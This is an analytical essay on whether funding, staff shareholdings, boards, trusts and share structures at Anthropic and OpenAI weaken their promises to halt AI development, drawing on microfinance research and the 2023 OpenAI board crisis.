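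Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested in June that some investors might pay less for the shares because of this public duty. If any did, demand from other investors made up for it. Two days before trading began, Anthropic was planning to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, for at most $64 billion. The offering raised $81.3 billion, and a private sale raised another $26 billion. Buyers may have been content to own a company that might put safety first. Or they may not have expected it to give up much money for safety, in which case Anthropic lost little by warning them.

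### Funding dates and policy dates

If investors were behind the weaker promises, one would expect policy changes to come close to funding deals. Many of them did.

| Date | Money | Stopping condition |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Amazon agrees to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic (25th) | Anthropic promises to pause (19th) |
| October–November 2024 | Amazon agrees to invest another $4 billion in Anthropic (22 November) | Anthropic loosens its tests (15 October) |
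| March 2025 | Anthropic raises $3.5 billion (3rd) | Anthropic drops its duty to define the next level's tests in advance (31st) |
| March–April 2025 | SoftBank agrees to lead OpenAI's round of up to $40 billion (31 March) | OpenAI lets itself adjust safeguards if a rival is careless (15 April) |
| May 2025 | No funding round | Anthropic drops protection against more kinds of insider (14th) |
| September 2025 | Anthropic raises $13 billion (2nd) | No change |
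| February 2026 | Anthropic raises $30 billion (12th) | Anthropic drops its promise to pause regardless of rivals (24th) |
| April 2026 | The Microsoft clause ends (27th) | OpenAI publishes principles that omit the promise to help a rival |
| June–July 2026 | Anthropic files a draft for its share offering (1 June) | Anthropic raises its threshold for automated research (8 July) |

The twelve days in February 2026 look the most suspicious. Anthropic is unlikely to have rewritten its central safety policy in under two weeks, so it was probably working on the new version while it was raising the money. Investors may have known about the change, and may have liked it.

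The dates cannot show that investors asked for the weaker promises. These companies make deals so often that most policy changes will fall near one. If a company announces a large deal every four months, about half of all days are within a month of a deal, and there is a one-in-four chance that two unrelated policy changes would both fall on such days. Improvements in the models may also explain the timing. When models get much better, investors offer more money, and the models come closer to the thresholds at which a promise would start to restrict the company. Funding rounds and weaker promises would then occur together even if investors had not asked for any change.

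The September 2023 row suggests the opposite. Anthropic made its strictest promise six days before announcing its largest investment up to then, so either Amazon did not mind the promise or it did not expect to still be an investor when the promise applied. A contract term or board minute in which investors asked for a weaker condition would settle the question. Such terms exist for OpenAI's corporate structure, but nobody has published any for a stopping condition at either company.

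### Can money buy the freedom to wait?

Amodei gave the opposite view on the day the shares were listed. He said the sale left Anthropic in a stronger financial position, which "only strengthens our resolve to do the right thing". NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reported both this view and Harvard law professor Roberto Tallarita's worry that the share price will react to costly safety decisions and give investors a reason to pressure the company.

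Amodei's argument has some merit. A company with two months' cash cannot refuse a large customer or hold back a finished model, however sincere its managers are. Mowshowitz counted $131 billion on hand at Anthropic in October and positive cash flow in the first half of the year. The share sales would have brought the total to roughly $235 billion, enough to pay for about twelve years of research computing at the early 2026 rate, so Anthropic could survive a six-month halt. Eleven days after the listing, it paused the general release of new advanced models, and the new shareholders did not prevent it.

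The same $235 billion covers only about half of the cloud commitments, though. Unspent cash lets a company wait, but AI companies raise cash to spend it on computers. Once they have signed the contracts, they need the revenue the next model is supposed to bring.

A company that can afford to wait may still not want to. Whatever the grown laboratory in the invented example held in reserve, a halt would have cost it $2 billion and a broken promise $300 million. Anthropic's own history is awkward for Amodei, because the company promised to pause when it was much poorer and withdrew the promise when it had just raised $30 billion. He could answer that it did so because of its rivals and not for lack of cash. That is consistent with the reasons the company gave, but it would also mean that more money does not remove the obstacle to pausing.

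### The experience of microfinance

Microfinance lenders make small loans to poor people, often women, whom ordinary banks turn away. Many started as charities and later took investors. There are hundreds of these lenders, so researchers can look for patterns that they couldn't find in a handful of AI companies. Researchers usually judge whether a lender has drifted from its mission by its average loan size, because poorer people tend to borrow less, and by the share of its borrowers who are women.

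The most disputed case is Compartamos, a Mexican nonprofit founded in 1990 that moved its lending into a for-profit company in 2000. On 20 April 2007 its owners sold 30% of the shares for about $450 million, and investors had tried to buy thirteen times as many. Borrowers were paying around 100% a year in interest, including tax. Muhammad Yunus, who founded Grameen Bank in Bangladesh, accused Compartamos of behaving like the moneylenders that microfinance was supposed to replace.

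The share sale cannot have caused those interest rates, because they were high years before it. Richard Rosenberg reviewed the sale in 2007 for CGAP, a microfinance centre based at the World Bank, and found that organisations with a public purpose had owned about two-thirds of the company. They had let it charge high rates partly so that it could grow from its own profits. A lender can therefore put growth ahead of its customers without pressure from the stock market.

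Compartamos is also a poor test of Amodei's argument, because existing owners sold all the shares in its offering and the lender received none of the money. Anthropic itself planned to sell 97% of the shares in its offering, so it would receive most of the money.

Later evidence from Compartamos is more favorable to investors. In a 29-month experiment with the economists Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman, the lender charged lower interest in some regions of Mexico than in others, across 80 regions in all. Borrowing rose so much at the lower rates that the lender's profits did not clearly fall. Shareholders have little reason to oppose a mission that reduces their profits so little.

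Studies of many lenders have mixed results. In 2007, Robert Cull, Aslı Demirgüç-Kunt and Jonathan Morduch compared 124 lenders in 49 countries. Among those that lent to individuals, the larger ones served fewer poor people and fewer women. This pattern was much weaker among those that lent to groups. In 2009 the same researchers looked at 346 lenders with nearly 18 million borrowers. The nonprofits made smaller loans to poorer people than the commercial banks did, and charged them more interest, since small loans cost more to manage. Both studies mainly compare lenders with each other, so they cannot establish that investors changed any of them. Investors may have chosen lenders that already served richer customers.

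Roy Mersland and Øystein Strøm used a better way to look for drift, analysing eleven years of data on 379 lenders. In 2010 they reported that the average loan had not grown across the industry, and that lenders had not shifted towards individual or city borrowers. Lenders with higher profit per customer tended to make larger loans, but those with lower costs tended to make smaller ones, so an efficient lender could satisfy its investors and keep serving the poor.

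This is somewhat reassuring for an AI company whose mission is to sell safe and useful products, but less so for one that has promised to stop, because a small loan still earns interest while a halted training run earns nothing. The closest equivalent to a halt in microfinance would be a lender slowing its own growth because borrowers were taking on too much debt. India's SKS Microfinance did not do this before it sold shares to the public in August 2010. Two months later, after reports of suicides among indebted borrowers, the state of Andhra Pradesh imposed severe restrictions on the industry, and many borrowers stopped repaying. SKS had already grown very quickly on private investors' money before the share sale, and competitors were ready to lend to anyone it turned away.

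## Do new staff and staff shareholdings change the condition?

When Anthropic went public in November 2026, its employees held shares worth an estimated $232 billion, according to NPR. That was more than twice the $107 billion the company had just raised from investors. Staff therefore have a financial reason to dislike a halt, as other shareholders do. They also have power that most shareholders lack, because nobody can train a model without them.

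Staff can help guard a promise to stop by objecting inside the company, refusing work, resigning or telling outsiders what they have seen. They can also use these means against the promise if their savings and careers depend on the company's growth.

### A larger and richer workforce

OpenAI had about 120 staff when MIT Technology Review profiled it in early 2020. It had about 770 in November 2023 and, by the New York Times' count, about 1,700 in September 2024. The Wall Street Journal put the number at roughly 4,000 at the end of 2025.

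Anthropic has grown even faster. The New York Times reported 160 employees in July 2023, two months before the company promised to pause, and NPR reported 5,300 at the listing. (Fortune's figure of "more than 2,500" in August 2026 was probably out of date.) The workforce doubled about every eight months on average, so at a typical moment half the staff had been there for less than eight months. Even if nobody had left, only about 3% of the staff at the listing could have been there in July 2023.

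The $232 billion is about $44 million per employee, though an engineer hired in 2022 will have far more than a salesperson hired last summer. The total probably excludes the seven co-founders, who each held more than $20 billion. If a halt cut the share price by a fifth, the average employee would lose almost $9 million. *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026) reported that Anthropic was offering software engineers at its "staff" grade a base salary of up to $405,000. The loss would equal more than twenty years of that salary.

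Staff at a private company can usually sell their shares only when the company arranges a sale. OpenAI arranged one in February 2024 at a valuation of $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier, and another in October 2025, when staff sold $6.6 billion of shares at a valuation of $500 billion. In early 2026 Anthropic planned a sale of $5–6 billion of shares at a valuation of about $350 billion. Outlook Business' *Anthropic Opens $5–6Bn Employee Share Sale at $350Bn Valuation* reported that the sale was open to current and former staff with at least a year's service.

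Anthropic's employees, other than the founders, could sell up to a tenth of their holdings on the first day of the listing. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) sets out the rest of the timetable. Four more batches, totalling up to 1.3 billion shares, can be sold between 15 December 2026 and 2 February 2027, and another 1.7 billion shares just after the annual results. The remainder can be sold in stages over the next year. These later batches include shares held by Anthropic's business partners as well as its staff.

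A halt would hurt staff most just before a sale date, because bad news can reduce what they get for the shares they are about to sell but not for those they have already sold. Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November, fifteen days before the first of those batches, when its staff still had to hold at least nine-tenths of their shares. Its leaders were evidently willing to risk some displeasure among staff.

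*Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the co-founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic shares. The pledge reduces what they would personally lose if a halt lowered the share price, but it would also leave less for the causes they support, so a sincere donor might still be reluctant to halt.

### The superstakeholder argument

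*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, published in the *Harvard Law Review* in 2025, makes the fullest case against relying on staff. It begins with the work of the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who coined "amoral drift" for the way public companies shed their social commitments. Suppose a bidder offers to buy a clean company and run it in a dirtier, more profitable way. A small shareholder may prefer the company clean, but her decision will hardly affect the outcome, so she accepts the offer. Boards that want to keep control foresee this and choose the dirtier strategy themselves. Hart and Zingales suggest taking power away from shareholders, such as by giving founders extra votes or making the board harder to replace. OpenAI and Anthropic both tried something similar.

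The article argues that this left the greater danger in place:

1. Few people can build a frontier model, so they can demand very high pay.
2. A young company has too little cash to pay them and cannot easily borrow it, so it gives them shares.
3. Someone on a plain salary wants a stable employer and gains little from a gamble that succeeds. Shares give that person a large part of the winnings, and an AI engineer can quickly find another job if the gamble fails.
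4. These employees now want much what investors want, but can do more to get it. If they leave together, they can cripple the company.
5. A board that answers to no shareholders can therefore still face strong pressure for profit, with nobody of comparable power pushing the other way.

The article calls staff who share in a company's profits "superstakeholders". It also applies the term to suppliers who share in the profits, above all Microsoft. Its main example is from November 2023, when nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to follow Altman to Microsoft. Staff had been waiting to sell shares, and some outside investors were backing out of buying them.

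This explains how staff could overrule a board, but it infers their motives from their shareholdings. The article acknowledges that it is speculating about events at OpenAI. Even staff with no shares might have signed out of loyalty to Altman, anger at a board that barely explained itself, or a belief that destroying the company would not improve safety. Being hard to replace also gives employees leverage whether they want to continue development or stop it. If a third of a laboratory's researchers refused to work on a model until its safeguards were ready, they could probably stop it. Wealth may even help, since someone with $44 million can afford to resign on principle.

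Hart and Zingales' example of a small shareholder suggests an answer to part of this objection. An engineer who is one of 5,300 may want a halt, yet reason that resigning won't cause one and that she will certainly lose any shares she has not yet earned. If most of her colleagues reason the same way, the company carries on although many of them would rather it stopped. Staff shares can therefore weaken a promise to stop even when staff don't put profit first. How much they weaken it is unproven, and nobody has published a comparison of employees with large and small holdings at OpenAI or Anthropic.

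The article also considers tying staff pay to safety. A company could award more shares after three years if it met its safety goals and fewer if it had accidents. Three years seemed too short, because dangerous superintelligent AI might be decades away, but that is less of a problem for Anthropic now that it has met its threshold for automated AI research. Deciding whether the company has met its goals is also difficult. Staff would receive shares based on tests that they helped to write, so the article suggests an outside referee, such as Anthropic's trust.

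### When objectors leave

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in late 2020 and early 2021 and created a second company racing to build stronger models. Their departure did not change OpenAI's Charter or noticeably slow OpenAI, which released ChatGPT in November 2022. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described the general problem that the members who care most about an organisation's quality are often the first to leave when it declines, so it loses the people whose complaints might have corrected it.

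In 2024 OpenAI lost many more of the people most worried about advanced AI. Jan Leike of the Superalignment team resigned in May, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and joined Anthropic the same month. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, had left in April after losing confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly. He told Fortune in August that the group working on AGI safety had shrunk from about thirty people to sixteen. Miles Brundage, who advised the company on its readiness for AGI, left in October. He said he wanted to work more independently, and that neither OpenAI nor any other leading laboratory was ready.

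If Kokotajlo's thirty people were all there in November 2023, the group fell from about 4% of OpenAI's staff to 1% in less than a year. His figures are rough, and other employees also worked on making the products safe. But OpenAI more than doubled its workforce over the same period, so the departures can't have left it short of staff. It lost some internal critics and its reputation suffered somewhat, but its October funding round went ahead.

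### The price of speaking

Until May 2024, employees who left OpenAI could also lose a great deal by criticising the company. Vox revealed that month that OpenAI asked them to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it or mention that the promise existed. If they refused, they could lose shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, and said the shares at stake were about 85% of his family's net worth.

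Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the terms. Vox then published company documents, signed by him, that allowed OpenAI to cancel shares. Within a week of the first report, OpenAI told former staff that it would not cancel their shares, and released them from the promise unless it was mutual. The company also said it had never taken back anyone's earned shares.

OpenAI's staff shareholdings may not have needed to change what employees wanted in order to keep them quiet. The terms made staff forfeit money for telling anyone that the company had broken a promise, whereas a precommitment usually makes a person forfeit money for breaking one. Even an employee who cared nothing for OpenAI's growth therefore had a reason to keep quiet. If everyone had done so, the public would not have learned how little computing power the Superalignment team received.

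Anthropic had used similar promises in some severance agreements, though a co-founder said in July 2024 that it had never tied them to earned shares. He said the company was removing the terms and would not enforce them against anyone with safety concerns. Anthropic made this a commitment in the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy.

Under the same version, staff can anonymously report possible breaches of the policy to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and Anthropic must protect them from retaliation. They can take complaints about the officer to a board member.

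The channel helps catch missed deadlines and skipped tests, but employees can use it only to report breaches of the current policy. Before February 2026, an employee could have reported that Anthropic was training a model whose safeguards were not ready. After the company dropped its promise to pause regardless of what rivals did, the same conduct would often not have broken the policy. The channel is also weak because the officer who receives the complaints helps the chief executive decide whether development should continue.

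### The letter of July 2026

Staff made their largest public appeal for restraint on 28 July 2026. In an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to back an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. This counts against the superstakeholder argument, since many signatories presumably owned valuable shares.

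This is only a modest difficulty, though. Even if all 1,100 signers had worked at Anthropic, they would have made up about a fifth of its staff that November. They also asked for tools that governments could use on every developer. In the invented example, a halt cost much less when rivals paused too, so an employee could sign such a letter without expecting to lose much. When OpenAI's staff wanted Altman back, they threatened to resign. No comparable number of employees has threatened to resign over a stopping condition.

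In September, Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The letter may have influenced him or made it safer for him to state a view he already held, or the letter and the essay may both have been reactions to the same events.

Anthropic has since given its employees a formal vote. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a special class of shares for staff other than the co-founders, which carry no economic rights and can be voted on only a few matters. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described them as tie-breakers on some corporate issues. Employees could use these votes to protect the mission from the founders, but they could also help the founders override the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which was appointed to guard it. Mowshowitz concluded from the filing that founders and employees together can overrule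 the Trust. Roberto Tallarita, the Harvard law professor, told NPR that they might do this in a dispute over whether to hold back a model for more tests. Most of the people casting these votes will also hold ordinary shares, which do have monetary value.

### Hiring for the mission

By the summer of 2026 Amodei was reportedly worried that money was making it harder to keep people who believed in Anthropic's mission. Fore, citing an Axios story, reported that the company had begun asking job candidates how they would feel if it gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its shares fell to zero. One candidate wrote on an anonymous forum that he had answered that he would not be happy. The question is a good one, but candidates can easily guess the preferred answer and lose nothing by giving it. Some were spending more than $4,000 on interview coaching.

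The best-known study of how hiring affects organizations with both social and commercial goals is about microfinance. *Building Sustainable Hybrid Organizations* (Battilana and Dorado, 2010) compares two Bolivian lenders that grew out of nonprofits and became commercial. Both needed loan officers who could serve the poor and also get the loans repaid. Hardly anyone had done that job in a commercial bank, so the lenders had to decide whom to train.

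| | Banco Solidario (BancoSol) | Caja Los Andes |
|---|---|---|
| Began commercial lending | 1992 | 1995 |
| Whom it hired | People with experience in social work or in banking | Mostly young graduates with little work experience |
| What its training stressed | The shared mission | How to make and collect loans well |
| What followed | The two groups fought, and the quarrels disrupted the bank | Much less conflict, and steadier growth |

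SSIR's *Turning a Profit by Helping the Poor* describes how, at BancoSol, politically radical social workers found themselves working for a bank and white-collar bankers found themselves holding meetings in a crowded public market. Each group already had a firm idea of what good work looked like. The recruits at Los Andes had fewer habits to unlearn and took their idea of the job from the bank. Battilana and Dorado concluded that an organisation with two purposes needs a common identity that balances them, and that hiring and training are the crucial early means of creating one. They also found that hiring and training can reduce the tension between the two purposes only so far.

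Two banks are too few to isolate the effect of hiring, and BancoSol later recovered. Caballero, Melgarejo and Ogliastri (2016), in *Banco Solidario S.A*, describe BancoSol as the leading Latin American bank for very small businesses five years after a new chief executive took over in 2000. A later study gives the general idea some support. Pinz (2024), in *Organizing logic multiplicity in hybrid organizations*, studied fourteen nonprofit lenders in Peru and Bolivia and proposed that a culture that aligns their different aims helps keep them stable.

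Hiring as Los Andes did might be risky for an AI company with a stopping condition. Graduates who learn the mission from their employer will probably accept it if the employer revises it. People who arrive with firm views about safety cause more arguments, but they are more likely to notice when a promise has changed and to say so. Harmony among staff helped the Bolivian banks because they had to balance two aims every day, but an AI company may need a few people who are willing to disrupt that harmony once so that it keeps its promise to halt.

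### What a test would need

Job advertisements give a rough idea of whom Anthropic is recruiting. In August 2026 it had more than 500 openings, including about 90 in sales, over 60 in AI research and engineering, and 47 in security. These numbers don't measure what recruits believe or whether their beliefs change after they join.

To test the claim about hiring, a researcher would need to know when each person joined, from what kind of job and why, preferably from records made at the time. The researcher would then need to ask the same people each year, anonymously, whether they would support a halt under stated conditions, and to record who objected and who left. Otherwise a company could seem to be changing its staff's minds when its doubters were resigning. This may soon matter at Anthropic, where Palazzolo, in *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?*, raised the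 possibility on listing day that newly rich staff would leave. The richest tend to be the earliest employees, including those who joined when the promise to pause was new.

The effect of shares is harder to isolate, because early recruits differ from later ones in much more than wealth. Anthropic's share sale in early 2026 allows a closer comparison. Staff with thirteen months' service could sell some of their shares and staff with eleven months' could not, though both groups had joined at nearly the same time and probably for similar reasons. If unsold shares make people reluctant to slow down, those who could sell should have been more willing to sign the July letter. A gap of ten percentage points would be unlikely to arise by chance with 300 people in each group, but easily could with 50. Those who sold may also have kept most of their shares, which would make any effect smaller. Anthropic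 has the start dates and sale records and could give them to an outside researcher without publishing anyone's name.

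## Can a board or a trust make a company stop?

Investors and most staff lose money when an AI company stops, so OpenAI and Anthropic each gave some power over the business to people whose job is to put its mission first. OpenAI has a nonprofit parent, and Anthropic has a trust that elects directors. Both businesses are also public benefit corporations, which changes how their directors may treat shareholders. DeepMind's ethics board worked in secret, so outsiders could not judge it. OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed much more. In 2023, OpenAI's directors tried to remove the chief executive.

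### What each legal form allows

Most large American companies register in Delaware. The directors of an ordinary Delaware company can pause a product if they think the pause will eventually pay off for shareholders, but they have less legal protection if the pause will only cost shareholders money. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave the Associated Press the example of Twitter. Elon Musk offered so much for it in 2022 that the directors would have had to sell even if they thought he would run it badly.

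The directors of a public benefit corporation have more room to refuse. Delaware law requires them to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and the public benefit named in its charter, but it does not specify how much weight to give each. They meet this duty if their decision is informed, free of conflicts of interest, and not so bad that no sensible person would approve it. A board could pass that test whether it halted for six months or carried on, so the law permits a halt but does not require one.

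The public benefit named in Anthropic's charter does not help much either, because neither the first version nor the current one describes a circumstance in which the company must stop. Willison (2026) found that the first charter, in 2021, named the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". The current one names humanity's long-term benefit.

Only shareholders can sue over the balance, so people whom a model might harm cannot do so unless they own enough shares. The minimum is 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. At the $83 a share that Anthropic (2026) set for its public offering, $2 million buys about 24,000 shares. OpenAI was worth $500 billion in October 2025, so a 2% stake would have cost $10 billion. A rich campaigner could therefore buy the right to sue Anthropic, but would have to convince a judge that no sensible director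 would have kept building.

A nonprofit parent has no owners. Its directors must serve its charitable purpose, can give up profit to do so, and can replace the directors of a business it controls. If they neglect that purpose, the state attorney general can sue them, though donors and the public usually cannot. In 2002, for example, Pennsylvania's attorney general won a court order that stopped the charitable trust controlling Hershey from selling the chocolate company. But he was defending a town that feared losing jobs, and an official with that priority might not want an AI company to stop.

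Anthropic's trust is a purpose trust, which serves an aim instead of named people. The people who benefit from an ordinary trust can sue a trustee who neglects them, but a purpose trust needs someone else with the right to enforce it. Lawyers who helped design Anthropic's trust wrote in 2023 that the company could enforce it, as could groups of shareholders who had held enough shares for long enough. The trustees may have to oppose these same parties, who have little reason to sue them for being too lenient with the company.

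### The dismissal of Sam Altman

In 2023, OpenAI's board had nearly as much formal power over the company as a board can have. It was the board of the nonprofit that controlled the business, and investors had no vote on its members. The six members were Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever, and three people from outside the company, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. Any four of them could dismiss the chief executive.

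On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outsiders removed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. They also removed Brockman as chairman, and he resigned from the company that day.

Executives and investors spent the weekend pressing for Altman's return. The directors refused, and on Sunday night they hired Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch, to replace Murati. Within hours Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team at Microsoft.

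On Monday OpenAI's staff sent the board a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. Microsoft had assured them that it had jobs for everyone. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed, including Sutskever, who said he regretted his part in the dismissal. According to the letter, the directors had told executives that allowing the company to be destroyed would be consistent with its mission.

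Late on Tuesday the two sides reached a deal. Altman returned as chief executive. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board, D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor and Larry Summers joined. Altman regained his board seat in March 2024, after a law firm reviewed the affair for the new board.

*As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the review traced Altman's dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to worries about AI safety, but Fortune (2026) described safety concerns as reportedly part of the motive. The two accounts may overlap, because Toner later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Her complaint was about his honesty, including his honesty about safety.

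The episode therefore tested whether a board can carry through an unpopular decision, and only indirectly whether it can halt work for safety. The directors used their legal power to remove Altman within a day, and no court put him back. They could have kept refusing to reinstate him, but they might have been left in charge of a company with almost no employees.

A board that ordered a halt would have some advantages over the board of 2023, because it could publish its evidence, leave a popular chief executive in office and set an end date. The 2023 directors told staff very little, so nobody knows how they would have responded to a documented danger. But a halt would be harder in one respect, because it would directly threaten the value of staff shares, a problem raised in the superstakeholder argument.

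Microsoft also had a licence to much of OpenAI's technology. The board could halt work only at OpenAI. If it had done so and the staff had left, they could have resumed similar work at Microsoft, which had no nonprofit parent.

### OpenAI's agreement with California

OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Its nonprofit is now the OpenAI Foundation, which holds a 26% stake in the new public benefit corporation, according to Stokel-Walker. The foundation controls the company through a special class of shares, Class N. In a memorandum of understanding with the California Attorney General (2025), OpenAI agreed that the foundation would have the sole power to appoint the company's directors, and the power to remove them, for as long as it holds those shares. Only the foundation's board can decide to give up the shares.

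The agreement is much stricter than ordinary public benefit law on safety and security. On these issues, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, so an investor who sued over a costly safety delay would have a weak case.

The foundation also has a Safety and Security Committee, which can order the company to reduce a risk and can halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own safety thresholds. Altman or a delegate normally decides on releases, but the committee can overrule them. This is the clearest power any outside body has to stop OpenAI or Anthropic.

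The agreement is less clear about training. It explicitly mentions halting releases but not halting training. It also has the committee oversee safety practices in "model development and deployment" and effectively gives it the right to approve the company's actions in that area. The committee could argue that this covers a dangerous training run. The company could answer that the parties would have mentioned training halts if they had meant to include them.

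The protections vary in how easily OpenAI can change them.

| What might change | Who must agree | What California receives |
|---|---|---|
| The company's mission | The foundation | 21 days' notice |
| The foundation's right to appoint directors | The foundation | 21 days' notice |
| The safety committee's authority | Presumably the foundation's board, which granted it | Advance notice, with no set period |
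| Ending the agreement | OpenAI and the attorney general, in writing | A veto |

Three weeks is enough time to ask a judge to block a change, but not to prepare much of a case. The committee's authority is less protected, because OpenAI could announce a change to it just one day in advance. But OpenAI also agreed that the committee "will continue to have" the power to halt releases, so California could argue that abolishing that power would break the agreement.

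The state can take such disputes to the Superior Court in San Francisco, but it may hesitate to do so in support of a halt. According to the agreement's opening pages, OpenAI provides thousands of jobs and more than a billion dollars a year in benefits to California's economy, and is expected to bring more hiring and tax revenue.

OpenAI also committed to publishing its 2018 Charter, which the agreement describes as the principles the company "will use to execute the Mission". In the Charter, OpenAI promised to help a careful rival. Its April 2026 principles omit that promise, but it has told a state official that it will follow the Charter. California therefore has some basis for asking what has happened to the promise.

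The larger weakness is that most of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so they are overseeing themselves. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit tax law, told Stokel-Walker that it was "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The agreement requires these directors to train each year on their separate duties. It also keeps the safety committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, off the company's board, and required one more director who sits only on the foundation's board within a year. OpenAI filled that place in September 2026 with Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who used to work there.

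The foundation has money at stake too. At the October 2025 valuation, its 26% share of the company was worth $130 billion. If a halt cut the company's value by a fifth, the foundation would have $26 billion less for its charitable work. Its directors will know about that loss, though they must ignore it when they decide on safety.

### Anthropic's trust before and after the share sale

The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust have no such conflict, because the trust's single Class T share lets it elect directors but brings it no money. The trust has five seats for trustees, who serve one-year terms and elect their successors, according to loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, comes from global health, and the newest appointee is Chris Stubbs, an astrophysicist (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*).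 Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety, which raises some doubt about whether its members would ever demand a halt.

The public offering in November 2026 changed how Anthropic fills its seven board seats.

| Seats on the board | Before the offering | After the offering |
|---|---|---|
| Elected by shareholders | Three: two by holders of common shares, one by investors with preferred shares | Three, in votes where the founders hold 50.1% |
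| Filled by the trust alone | Four, one of them vacant | Three |
| Filled by the trust with the nominating committee's consent | None | One |

News accounts differ on whether the trust chooses three or four of the seven directors. Stokel-Walker counted four, the number of Class T seats, which make up the majority described on the cover of the prospectus. But the Associated Press reported that the trust elects only three of these directors by itself. It nominates the fourth, who could break a tie, but cannot appoint or remove that person unless the board's nominating committee agrees.

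The Associated Press expected the founders to control the nominating committee. Nasdaq, where Anthropic is listed, normally requires independent directors on such committees, but it exempts "controlled companies", where one holder chooses most of the directors. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains that Anthropic qualifies because of the trust's power over the board, and that it used the exemption to put its president and co-founder, Daniela Amodei, on the committee. The trust's power over the board therefore made it possible for a founder to help block the trust's nominee.

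The trust had not fully used its position before the offering either. One of its directors, Jay Kreps, resigned in May 2026, and loops found the seat still empty in October. For at least four months, the trust's directors therefore held only three of the six filled seats, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie.

There are four other classes of shares. The founders jointly hold a single Class F share, which gives them 50.1% of the general vote. Other employees hold Class E shares, public investors hold Class A, and business partners hold Class N, which carries almost no votes. In *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, Popular AI (2026) warns against adding the founders' 50.1% to the trust's board majority, because they are votes on different things.

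The trust's critics have long asked how shareholders could get rid of it. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* quotes two ways from an earlier charter. One required 85% of the general vote, excluding the trust's votes, and the other required separate approval from the founders, the earliest investors and three-quarters of the later investors. By October 2026, loops had found no way in the charter to override the trust without its consent, but presumed that a large majority of shareholders could dissolve the trust under the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

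If Mowshowitz is right that founders and employees can now overrule the trust together, they could do so without any outside investor's support, which neither of the older routes allowed. He also expects the trust to end up running Anthropic once enough founders have left. KSL adds that directors will serve staggered three-year terms after the founders' special share lapses, so a buyer or a rebellious majority would need longer to take over the board.

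### A six-month halt

Suppose that Anthropic is training a model that the trustees think too dangerous to continue. They want a six-month training halt, and the founders do not. The dispute might go like this:

1. The trustees ask the company to stop. They cannot order it to, because Anthropic's prospectus denies them any authority over daily management or strategy. They can advise, and they can change directors.
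2. The three directors whom the trust chose freely propose a halt to the board. They may refuse, since a director must use independent judgement and is not the trust's delegate. The trust could then replace them, which takes time while training continues.
3. The three directors elected with the founders' votes oppose the halt. The board is now split three to three.
4. The seventh director decides. If this person votes against the halt, it fails, and the trust cannot remove the director without the nominating committee's consent.
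5. If the seventh director supports the halt, it passes by four votes to three. The board can then instruct the chief executive to stop, and dismiss him if he refuses.

The founders could not cancel that decision with their 50.1%, because under Delaware law the board manages the company. They could ask employees to join them in overruling the trust. They could also threaten to leave and take staff with them, as happened at OpenAI, although anyone who left Anthropic would lose any shares they had not yet earned.

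To stop the company, the trustees therefore need a director they did not choose on their own to agree, and then staff to cooperate. If the seventh seat were empty and the old rule on ties still applied, Dario Amodei would cast the deciding vote on whether to overrule his own decision. The trust also has a say over outside reviews of risk reports, but the reviewers cannot order a halt either.

The arrangement works much better when the founders want to halt and the trustees have doubts. The founders run the company, so they could begin halting at once, and the trust would have to find four directors to make them start again.

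At OpenAI, a similar dispute over releasing a finished model would take fewer steps, because the foundation's safety committee could block the release directly. An outside body that had no financial stake, like Anthropic's trust, and could block a release directly, like OpenAI's committee, would be stronger than both, but neither company has one.

### Do founders' votes protect the mission?

The case for founder control begins with the founders' small stakes in Anthropic. Dario Amodei owns about 2%, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*. With one vote per share, fund managers could outvote him on the board seats that shareholders fill. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the special votes would help insulate the founders from such pressure. Anthropic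 can also issue more ordinary shares to pay for computers without reducing the founders' 50.1%.

The structure has respectable precedents. Lichtenberg compared it with that of the New York Times, where the Ochs-Sulzberger family elects most of the directors through special shares and has kept the paper from buyers who might lower its quality. Founder control protects decisions like Anthropic's November pause on releasing new advanced models, because shareholders who disliked the pause had no realistic way to vote it down.

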